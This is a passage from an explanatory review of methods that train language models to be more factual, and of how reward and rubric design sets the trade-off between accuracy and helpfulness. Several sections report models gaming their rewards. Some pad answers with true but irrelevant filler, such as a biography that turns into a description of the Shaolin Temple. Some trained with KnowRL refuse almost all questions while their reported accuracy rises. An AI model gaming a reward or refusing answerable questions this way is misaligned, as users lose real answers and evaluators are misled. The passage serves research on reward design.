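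In a pilot study by Lin, Gao and colleagues, training the 7B version on more accurate answers made it less accurate. The model's biographies had a precision of 39.1% when it wrote them unaided and 55.4% when it used retrieved text. After it was trained to prefer the biographies written with retrieval to its unaided ones, its precision without retrieval fell to 23.5%. They argue that the more accurate biographies contained facts the model did not know, so it learned to state specific facts whether it knew them or not. Training on pairs made only from the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, raised precision from 37.9% to 41.6%.

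FLAME therefore fine-tunes the model on its own earlier answers to instructions that call for facts, and on human answers to creative instructions. The model first sorts the instructions into these two groups, because factual precision hardly matters for creative requests such as a story about a pig that goes to the moon. Preference training then uses some pairs of answers ranked by how well they follow the instruction and others ranked by their share of correct facts. FLAME discards a factual pair if its two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction, so the model is less likely to learn accuracy at the expense of helpfulness.

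The win rates below are against the model with ordinary training, on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and preference training | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, factual pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
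| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

FLAME gained 5.6 points of precision with no loss in win rate. Training only on factual pairs raised a model's win rate from 27.1% to 40.8%, though ordinary preference training raised it more. Lin, Gao and colleagues take the 40.8% as a sign that training for factuality alone makes a model less helpful, but the opponent in those comparisons had received a full round of instruction-following training that the model had not.

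### FactAlign

*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels single answers as good or bad instead of ranking pairs. An answer is good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, which requires many supported claims and few unsupported ones. The method also labels each sentence, as good only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it, so the model can learn which sentence of a long answer was at fault. Training ran for three rounds, each with newly written answers, and mixed in general data about which answers people and models prefer.

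| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 66.8 → 135.1 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 4.41 → 5.70 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 81.5 → 106.7 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 6.58 → 6.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 121.5 → 132.6 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 7.38 → 7.44 |

After training, Gemma's answers had twice as much content and slightly higher precision. Because they were so much longer, the number of unsupported claims per answer rose from about 15 to about 28. A reader who acts on individual claims would therefore encounter more false ones.

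Gemma's large gain on MT-Bench may have little to do with factuality. The model had only been through supervised fine-tuning, so the general preference data could have made it more helpful without any factual training. The other two models had already been through preference training, and their scores hardly changed.

FLAME and FactAlign also share a weakness as tests of the tension, because they measured helpfulness mostly on questions that don't call for facts. MT-Bench covers many kinds of task, and FLAME's classifier labeled only 241 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions as factual. If a model had started to pad its factual answers, these scores might not have shown it.

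### A reward with three terms

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured win rates on the factual questions themselves. They used online reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B, which also had to write out its reasoning before each answer. For an answer with *T* claims, *S* of them supported,

reward = *S* ÷ (*T* + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + *S*) + *μ* × *w*

where *w* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

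The first term is close to factual precision. The added 1 avoids division by zero when an answer makes no claims, but it also rewards saying more. An answer with a single true claim earns 0.50, and one with thirty true claims earns 0.97.

The second term rewards detail directly, and the weight *λ* sets how strongly. Because of the logarithm, each additional claim adds less, so going from 20 to 40 supported claims adds about as much reward as going from 10 to 20.

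The third term rewards relevance and general quality. The untrained model writes its own answer to the question and then judges whether the trained model's answer is better. With *μ* at 0.1, winning this comparison is worth as much as ten points of precision.

The table shows the results, averaged over six sets of questions, when Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the model with different parts of the reward. GPT-4o judged the final win rates against the untrained model.

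| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, light detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, heavy detail (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

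The main result comes from the version with precision and relevance, which raised precision by 23 points. The number of supported claims rose by 23%, even though the model made fewer claims in total, about 40 instead of 46. GPT-4o preferred its answers slightly more than half the time.

For example, when asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model named a false founder, invented a number of emergency visits per year, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out these claims and added the street address and the hospital's origin as an almshouse in 1736. It also wrote that the address makes the hospital "easily accessible to a large population", which gives the reader almost no information.

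### Irrelevance or missing detail

With the precision reward alone, the model's answers had more supported claims than before and less than half as many unsupported ones, but they lost more comparisons than they won. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues looked at the answers, they found true but general statements that had little to do with the question, rather than answers that said too little. One answer had a single sentence on Leon Wildes, followed by an account of immigration law.

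Other results also show that answers with more supported claims don't necessarily win more comparisons. The model rewarded for both detail and precision made 63% more supported claims than the untrained model but had the lowest win rate in the table. Judges tend to favor long answers, so the extra length should have helped, if anything. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model made 17.5 supported claims per answer, a quarter fewer than before, but still won 51.0% of comparisons. Adding the relevance term to the precision reward reduced supported claims by one per answer and raised the win rate by 11 points.

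A model can raise its score by padding an answer with general statements, because these are rarely false. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, 12 of them supported, and the judge prefers it to the reference answer. Without a detail term, it scores 12/21 plus a relevance bonus of 0.1, or 0.67. If the model adds ten true but irrelevant claims and loses the comparison as a result, the answer scores higher, at 22/31 = 0.71, even though it still contains every error. The 0.1 bonus was enough to keep the win rate above 50% in the main experiment, but it does not rule out padding.

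*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a reward that removes this incentive. An answer earns 1 if the evidence supports everything in it and 0 if not, so adding true filler cannot make up for an error. Like the all-or-nothing rule in FACTS Grounding, this reward favors very short answers, so the method also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also tried preference training on fixed pairs of answers that differed widely in precision. They kept only pairs of similar length, because more precise answers tend to be shorter and the model would otherwise have learned to write less. This model reached 67.8% precision with 25.7 supported claims per answer, both close to the main result. However, it won only 37.8% of comparisons, and the selection of pairs had not favored relevant answers.

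The evidence for irrelevance is good but indirect. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not count irrelevant claims, and their relevance term rewards anything that raises the judge's rating, including clear organization, so part of the 11-point gain may have come from better writing. They also had no humans check the answers. Because they used VeriScore for both training and evaluation, though with different underlying models, some of the gain in precision may reflect a closer fit to VeriScore's judgments more than greater accuracy.

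### Knowledge-consistency training

An experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues shows that a model can also lose content when it is trained for truth alone. Their method aims to make a model state as much as possible of what it knows and nothing beyond that. Before training, they build the lists of facts described earlier, one for each question. The reward has three factual parts: how much of the list an answer covers, how often it gets those facts right when it mentions them, and how likely all its claims are to be true, as estimated by a small model trained for this purpose. Smaller terms cover general quality, length and format.

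Because the lists and the small model exist before training starts, the reward needs no web searches. It took 2 seconds to compute in parallel, compared with about 11 seconds for a reward based on FActScore or VeriScore.

They trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights on these parts. The table shows results on two question sets, LongWiki and LongFact. Recall is at *K* = 32 for LongWiki and *K* = 64 for LongFact, and the win rate is against the model before this training.

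| Factual reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.614 | |
| List of facts only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.672 | 0.729 | 95.0% |
| List and truthfulness | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.793 | 0.633 | 36.8% |

On LongWiki, rewarding truthfulness alone cut recall by almost half, so the model became more accurate by saying much less. When the model was also rewarded for covering a list of facts, precision still rose by 12 points and recall did not fall.

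The same loss of content does not explain the win rate of 36.8%, which comes from LongFact, where recall rose slightly. On Factory, a harder set of questions, recall also rose slightly, yet the truthfulness-only model won just 15.3% of comparisons. Its answers must have lost for some reason other than a shortage of supported claims. This fits Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' finding that helpfulness can fall while detail rises, although Li, Wang and colleagues did not test relevance separately.

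Adding detail can also raise a model's win rate. In another experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, a version of the model trained with FActScore as its main reward won 29.6% of comparisons on LongFact. When the reward also counted claims, the model won 70.3%. But Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw the win rate fall when they added a detail term to the precision reward. The result presumably depends on whether the model finds relevant things to add, which a count of claims does not measure.

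The win rates near 95% are less impressive than they look because the opponent was a model with no chatbot training, which answered by following ten examples in its prompt. But a version that started from a trained chatbot, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, also had a 97.6% win rate on LongFact. Its recall rose from 0.412 to 0.686 and its precision from 0.788 to 0.808. Its answers were probably much longer too, so a judge's preference for length may explain part of its win rate.

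### An attempt to reproduce five methods

Amatya and colleagues tested whether results like these hold when someone else runs the training. They rebuilt FLAME, FactAlign, two methods from 2026 (KnowRL and FAITH), and the method from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. They first followed each method's original setup as closely as they could, then used all five to train Llama 3.1 8B and compared the resulting models on the same questions.

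#### FLAME's win rate

Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME at its full size of 70 billion parameters. Its biographies had a FActScore of 54.2%, compared with 51.6% after ordinary training, a gain of 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6. But FLAME won only 37.7% of comparisons with the ordinary model, well below the published 51.2%. Controlling for length raised the win rate only to 38.6%, so shorter answers don't explain the loss.

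The loss may come from the reconstruction. Lin, Gao and colleagues had not released their code or the models that ranked the answers, and the version of GPT-4 that judged the original comparisons no longer existed. In the reproduction, the factual version was already behind after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference pairs. It won 19.3% of comparisons with the fully trained ordinary model, while the ordinary version at the same stage won 26.1%. In the original study, the factual version was slightly ahead at that point. Amatya and colleagues had to rebuild the fine-tuning data, which are thus a likely source of the difference, but with one training run they could not isolate the cause. Still, FLAME was the best-known evidence that a model can become more factual without becoming less helpful, and an independent team could not repeat the helpfulness result.

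#### FactAlign's trained model

FactAlign did better. Amatya and colleagues tested the Llama 3 model that Huang and Chen had released and found that it made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the original Llama. But factual labels alone were not enough to keep the answers good. When Amatya and colleagues trained Gemma 2B without the general preference data, the model got worse. Huang and Chen had seen the same thing when they left out those data, and had noticed that the model began to repeat itself.

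#### A reward for refusing

KnowRL shows how a factual reward can teach a model to stop answering. For short questions, it gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 1 for declining to answer. A model with probability *p* of being right earns an average of 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 by answering. That is more than 1 only if *p* is above two thirds, so on hard questions the model does best by refusing.

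In four of Amatya and colleagues' first runs, the model refused 97% to 100% of the questions by the end of training. A fifth run, with the supervised stage and learning rate from the original KnowRL paper, kept refusals at about 0.2%. But the released KnowRL model refused 93.0% of 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because the calculation leaves out refusals.

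FAITH lost content in another way. Its training data consist of short answers to trivia questions, and the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3.

#### The common test

The table shows the results for all five methods on the same model. Precision is measured with VeriScore, and the last column is the share of TruthfulQA questions answered correctly.

| Training | Biographies: precision | Biographies: supported claims | Other questions: precision | Other questions: supported claims | TruthfulQA |
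|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 12.0 | 61.8% | 19.9 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 62.1% | 18.2 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 59.8% | 18.1 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 11.3 | 58.2% | 20.8 | 40.3% |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | 34.2% | 10.1 | 62.4% | 17.6 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 10.1% | 0.1 | 17.0% |

None of the methods was clearly better than no training. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but only because it made so few claims. The method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did slightly but significantly better than the untrained model on one measure, F1@20 for biographies after irrelevant claims were removed.

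These results are much weaker evidence against the methods than they appear. Amatya and colleagues trained one fairly small model once with each method, and they trained only small adapters, which are extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. For Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, they ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and they write that the result is weak evidence about the full method. They had predicted a small gain before evaluating it. In the first of two such runs, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on the other questions, roughly a tenth of the published gains, while the number of supported claims fell.

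The common test was also unfair to FLAME. FLAME depends on training a model on its own answers, but in this test Llama 3.1 8B learned from answers that Llama 2 70B had written. According to Lin, Gao and colleagues' pilot study, training on another model's knowledge makes a model less factual.

The measurements are unstable. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported a precision of 25.9% for the untrained Llama's biographies, while Amatya and colleagues got about 35% for the same model with the same metric. That difference is larger than any gain they found for a method that still wrote full answers.

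#### Did training add filler?

Amatya and colleagues also argue that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward encourages filler claims. The reward rose with the number of such claims in an answer, and some answers scored highly despite ignoring the question. Asked for a biography of a humorist named Shaolin, the model said it might not know him, then described the Shaolin Temple in China. The precision term for this answer was 0.84. In a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, the model mistook the subject for a singer and ended up describing the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

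These examples come from a run without the relevance term, but adding it back made no measurable difference. The judge preferred the trained model's answer in about a third of cases, so the term contributed only 0.03 to the average reward.

The reward allows filler, but this short training run did not clearly produce more of it. Filler claims, which are supported but not relevant, averaged 1.4 per biography for the untrained model and 1.1 for the trained one. On the other questions, the averages were 4.0 and 4.4. The untrained model already tended to change the subject when it had little information about a person. Longer training might well strengthen this tendency, as the fall in win rates in the original experiments suggests.

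The common test did not measure win rates, so it bears on whether the methods improve factuality and not on what the improvement costs.

### More factual, less faithful

Improving factuality can also make a model rely less on a document it is told to answer from, because it may rely more on its memory instead. Win rates on open questions would not show this problem.

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, tested the effects of making models more factual with methods that change how a model computes its answer without changing its weights. Some compare the word probabilities from two models, or from two stages of the same model, and favor words that the stronger one rates as more probable than the weaker one does. Others shift the model's internal activity in a direction associated with true answers.

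In this test, the model receives new facts, often false ones, and must answer a question that depends on them. For example, the prompt includes the statements that Stan Lee created the television show WWE Velocity and that the official language of the United States is German. The model must then name the official language of the country of the creator's spouse. If it follows the prompt, it should answer German. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with three worked examples in the prompt. The TruthfulQA scores are from a multiple-choice version.

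| Method | TruthfulQA | Answers that follow the supplied facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 68.5% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 52.3% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 51.9% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 26.7% |

All four methods made the model less faithful to the prompt. TruthX reduced faithfulness the most, although it also helped most on TruthfulQA. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, TruthX cut the share of faithful answers from 82.5% to 26.5%. Bi and colleagues found that the methods raised the probability of words from the model's memory and lowered the probability of words from the supplied facts.

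Users would want some of this behavior. One answer that counted as a failure pointed out that the official language of the United States is not German. Models score well on the test by accepting falsehoods, so it can't distinguish healthy doubt from stubbornness. But the same habit would do harm when the document is right and the model's memory is out of date, as when a shop has just changed its return policy. Bi and colleagues did not test FLAME or the other training methods, which may affect faithfulness differently.

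A developer who needs faithfulness can train for it directly. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a system that compresses long records of what users did and answers questions about them. The reward for its answers covered made-up events, omissions, wrong dates, faulty reasoning and completeness, all checked against the full original record. On 1,000 questions, the share of answers with made-up content fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 56.0% to 90.0%. Completeness hardly changed, at 91.5%, though slightly more answers missed something. This setting is much easier than an open question because the record contains everything a complete answer could include, so the judge can see what is missing as well as what is false.

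## Deciding how much to say when the model is unsure

Training can change what a model writes, but a model with fixed knowledge still has to decide which of its uncertain claims to include. Suppose a correct claim is worth *g* to the reader and a wrong one costs *l*. A claim with probability *p* of being true is then worth, on average,

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

Leaving it out is worth 0, so including it pays if

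*p* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

If an error does four times as much harm as a correct claim does good (*g* = 1, *l* = 4), the cut-off is 4/5, or 0.8.

Suppose a model could make four claims in answer to a question, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 of being correct. The table shows which claims it should keep under different penalties for error, with *g* = 1.

| Cost of an error | Cut-off | Claims kept | Expected correct claims | Expected precision |
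|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.05 | 76% |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 3 | 2.55 | 85% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 | 1.85 | 92.5% |
| 12 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.95 | 95% |

Each step down the table raises precision but removes content, and no row is best for every reader. When an error counts as −4, the two safest claims are worth 1.25 together, while all four are worth −0.75, so the fuller answer does more harm than good.

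The formula also shows why an answer should leave out filler claims. They are worth nothing to the person who asked, so *g* is 0 and the cut-off is 1, which even a near-certain claim doesn't reach.

Changing the cut-off only moves the model along the curve formed by the four rows, whereas better knowledge moves the whole curve. For example, if a search confirms the third claim and raises its probability from 0.7 to 0.98, a model with a cut-off of 0.8 keeps three claims instead of two. The new answer has 2.83 expected correct claims at 94% precision, both higher than for the old answer.

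The model's confidence estimates must also distinguish doubtful claims from reliable ones. If the model kept the 0.5 claim instead of the 0.9 claim, its two-claim answer would have only 1.45 expected correct claims, at 72.5% precision. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are true. Lowering all of an overconfident model's estimates by the same rule helps it find the right point on the curve. Correcting the estimates separately for different kinds of claim, such as dates and occupations, can also change how the claims are ranked and so move the curve itself.

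### A level of factuality set by the user

How much an error matters depends on what the answer is for, so in *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user set what share of the facts must be correct. They trained Mistral-7B, a mid-sized model, to write biographies that meet this requirement.

To make the training data, they had the model write a biography and GPT-4 split it into separate facts. They asked the model whether each fact was true and used its probability of answering "True" as its confidence. They then removed facts one at a time, starting with the least certain, until the share of correct facts reached the required level. GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph. Repeating this for ten levels, from 10% to 100%, produced 3,302 training examples. Because each example is a shortened version of the model's own text, this method avoids the problem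 in FLAME's pilot study, where a model learned to state facts it did not know.

The table shows the percentage of test biographies that met the required level.

| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about factuality | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Instruction and training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

At the strictest setting, 23.6% of the trained model's biographies contained only verified facts, compared with none of the untrained model's. A fully correct biography also meets an 80% requirement, so a user who needs 80% would do better to ask for 100%.

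The instruction is ambiguous. Asking for information to which the model assigns, say, 80% certainty sounds like setting a cut-off for each claim, but the score measures the share of correct facts in the whole biography. In the four-claim example, a cut-off of 0.8 keeps two claims, while requiring 80% precision allows three.

Gong and colleagues report that the trained model included more information than the untrained one at the same level of factuality. The gap was small, though, and their definition of informativeness varies between counting only supported facts and counting all facts, right or wrong. The results therefore support the claim that training can teach a model to respond to a requested level, but are weaker evidence of how much useful content it keeps.

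### Deleting a claim or making it vaguer

A developer can also choose the cut-off using examples that people have checked. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to give a guarantee about future ones.

For each checked answer, a program finds the lowest confidence cut-off that removes every error. Suppose there are nine checked answers, and the developer wants at least 80% of future answers to be free of errors. The developer sorts the nine cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the eighth. The cut-off required for a tenth answer is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the order, so the eighth cut-off has an 8 in 10 chance of being strict enough for that answer. With *n* checked answers and an allowed failure rate of *α*, the developer uses the cut-off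 in place (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up.

The guarantee holds only on average across questions, and only if new questions resemble the checked ones. It also doesn't ensure that answers are useful, since an empty answer contains no errors.

In theory, the method "backs off" by replacing an uncertain claim with a less specific one. For example, it could say that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky instead of on a farm at Hodgenville, Kentucky. In the experiments, however, Mohri and Hashimoto deleted uncertain claims instead of making them less specific. They measured confidence in a claim by how often it also appeared in five other answers to the same question. The share of GPT-4's biographies without errors rose from about 25% to 80%, and about half of the claims remained. One journalist's biography lost his birth date and award nominations but kept his newspaper, books and teaching.

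Deleting an uncertain claim discards related knowledge that the model has. A model may be unsure that someone was born in London but almost certain that the person was born in England. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have the model write increasingly vague versions of each uncertain claim and estimate its confidence in each. The answer then includes the most specific version whose confidence is above the cut-off.

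They measure how much a claim about a person says by how many people it fits:

information = 1 − log(people who fit the claim) ÷ log(all people)

Based on counts in Wikidata, a public database, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Suppose a wrong claim scores −0.5, and the model is 70% sure of London and 95% sure of England. Claiming London then has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.39 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, and claiming England has an expected score of 0.24. Deleting the claim scores 0, so the vaguer claim is the best choice.

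Goren and colleagues tested this on five models by plotting the error rate against the share of information kept. Making doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them reduced the area under this curve by an average of 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on questions about other subjects. The largest reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Human readers and model judges generally preferred the revised answers to the originals, although how strongly depended on the model. More cautious answers therefore don't have to seem less helpful, at least if they replace doubtful details with vaguer ones instead of dropping them.

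A model can make a claim so vague that it is no longer useful. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, trained a model to rewrite claims at a requested level of certainty. At one level, it shortened a birth date of May 8, 1994 to the year 1994. At a stricter level, it wrote that the person was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate," which tells the reader nothing. A rubric can reward precision by giving, for example, two points for the full date, one for the year and none for anything vaguer. A claim checker that only counts supported claims would give the date and the year equal credit.

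Another option is to keep the specific claim and state how certain it is, so that readers can decide whether that is certain enough for them. But Jiang and colleagues note that it is unclear what probability words such as "likely" mean. Even "an 80% chance" may describe how sure the model is rather than how often such statements are true. Readers may also penalize caution itself, as crowdworkers did in Hosking and colleagues' experiment by reporting more errors in cautious answers.

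### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. If abstaining earns *a* points, answering pays when

*p* > (*l* + *a*) ÷ (*g* + *l*)

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even if that chance is only 1 in 365, as it is for a random guess at a stranger's birthday.

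In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making things up partly because benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know." In the tenth, WildBench, a model judge scores answers from 1 to 10 using a rubric, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented details. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because the benchmarks still reward guessing when the search finds nothing. In their view, separate tests for made-up claims would not help enough while most of the main benchmarks still penalize abstention.

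They propose that each question state a confidence level *t* and a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with 0 for abstaining. With this penalty, the formula gives a cut-off of exactly *t*. A level of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3 points, and 0.9 requires 9. Stating the level matters because a model can't adapt to a penalty it isn't given, and models with different degrees of caution would otherwise score highest under different penalties.

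But models do not reliably follow such a rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At *t* = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention further, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. The option to abstain affected the models far more than the penalty for being wrong did. In a separate test, the models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was correct.

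*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) used a similar prompt with a varying penalty and, according to Moon, also found that abstention hardly changed. Moon cites a more favorable result from a 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, in which four leading models abstained more often as *t* rose. But when *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored worse than if they had always abstained.

A program outside the model can apply the cut-off instead. In Moon's tests, this ensured that the model never answered more questions as *t* rose. But when Moon adjusted the confidence estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, the program did worse at *t* = 0.75 than the prompt with the "I abstain" line.

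Rewards during training seem to have a stronger effect than instructions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives short answers 1 point if they are correct or express uncertainty, and 0 if they are wrong. By the formula, the cut-off is 1, so a model that maximized only this reward would abstain unless it was certain. The method also penalizes departures from the model's original behavior, which probably prevents this. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from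 22.3% to 40.2%. It answered about 27% of all the questions incorrectly, down from more than half before training.

### Training for the more specific true answer

A penalty for errors can lead a model to give safe but vague answers. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) counters this by rewarding specificity as well as truth. For example, "the United States", "Honolulu" and "the Kapiolani Medical Center" are all correct answers to the question of where Barack Obama was born. *InFact* sorts the correct answers to each question into levels, with the most specific at level 1. A correct answer at level *j* scores 1 ÷ √*j*, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1.

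A level 1 answer is therefore better than abstaining if its chance of being right is above 50%. Less informative answers earn less, so they need a higher chance of being right. A level 4 answer, for example, earns only 0.5 and needs a chance above 67%.

In the first, simpler stage of training, the model learns to give an answer one level more specific if its answer was correct but not at the most specific level, and to say that it doesn't know if its answer was wrong. The reward is then used to rank answers for preference training.

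Llama 3.1 8B's informativeness score on GRANOLA QA, whose questions have answers at several levels of detail, rose from 53.4 to 64.2. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 53.5% to 70.1%. But it abstained more often, so correct answers fell from 53.5% to 47.2% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 46.5% to about 20%.

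The model lost about 6 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid about 26 wrong ones, although Cohen and colleagues describe this as an improvement without a trade-off. The exchange is worthwhile if an error does at least a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. Training also did more than make the model cautious. When they applied a simple confidence cut-off to the original model instead, it did worse on both measures, with 61.6% of the questions it answered and 39.5% of all questions correct.

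The trained model may have made some answers longer without making them more detailed. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of its mistakes and found that in 13% of them its answer was much longer than the original model's. A rubric that rewards specificity should therefore name the details that earn credit.

### Natural wording without new errors

A cut-off decides which claims to include, but a faithful answer can also seem unhelpful because it copies its source clumsily. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with collaborative decoding, which changes how the model picks each word.

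The model calculates two sets of scores for the next word, one with the source in the prompt and one without it. The method mixes them:

mixed score = *α* × score with source + (1 − *α*) × score without source

The weight *α* rises when the two sets disagree or when the model is more confident with the source. The source therefore influences facts more than the words between them, which depend more on the model's usual phrasing. A second step raises the scores of likely words that are closely related to the source. In one example, the model's memory favors 14 seasons for Michael Jordan's career, and this step helps the model choose 15, the number in the source.

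On a set of conversations about supplied facts, a model judge rated 90.8% of Llama 2 7B's replies as faithful with collaborative decoding, up from 86.9% when the model always chose its most likely next word. Its wording also became more varied, with the score rising from 31.4 to 35.6. A method that only strengthens the influence of the source was about as faithful, at 90.4%, but reduced variety to 29.2. Human annotators found collaborative decoding significantly more faithful than the methods they compared it with, and preferred it for naturalness 1.5 times as often as the standard method.

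One measure, using the source without copying it, did not improve, scoring 29.9 compared with 30.0 for the standard method. More importantly, Yang and colleagues define expressiveness as natural, varied and engaging conversation, not as the amount of content. Their results show that a model can be faithful without sounding stiff, but not whether faithful answers lose depth. A rubric should therefore score natural wording separately from depth.

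### Setting the cut-off in a rubric

A rubric's weights determine how confident a model should be before it includes a claim, even if the rubric's author didn't intend them to. If a correct claim earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.25, a model maximizes its expected score by including any claim with more than a 20% chance of being right. A penalty of 12 raises that cut-off to 92%. The lower penalty suits brainstorming, where the user can easily discard a bad idea, and the higher one suits a drug dose.

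A medical rubric should not set a high cut-off for everything, though. If a warning about a possible heart attack earns 20 points when it is needed and a false alarm loses 1, the warning is worth giving whenever the probability that it is needed is above 1/21, or about 5%. The rubric's author therefore has to set a cut-off for each kind of claim, not just for the subject.

The penalty also works only if the judge notices the error. If the judge catches a share *d* of false claims and gives the others full credit, a false claim earns (1 − *d*) × *g* − *d* × *l* on average. With *g* = 1 and *l* = 4, the cut-off is 0.8 if the judge catches every error, 0.6 if it catches half, and 0 if it catches only one in five. At a cut-off of 0, a model gains by including every claim it can generate. Raising the penalty would restore the cut-off, but it would also increase the penalty for true claims that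 the judge wrongly rejects, which VeriScore seems to do often. Giving the judge better evidence avoids this problem.

Credit for stated uncertainty should depend on whether the claim is true, because a fixed bonus for words such as "may" would teach a model to hedge everything. One suitable rule is a version of the Brier score, a standard measure for weather forecasts:

credit = 0.25 − (*q* − *y*)²

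where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A claim stated at 90% earns 0.24 if true and loses 0.56 if false, while one stated at 50% earns nothing either way. A model gets the highest expected credit by stating the probability it actually assigns to the claim. The rubric should apply this rule only to claims that bear on the question, since a model could otherwise collect points by adding trivial statements at 99%.
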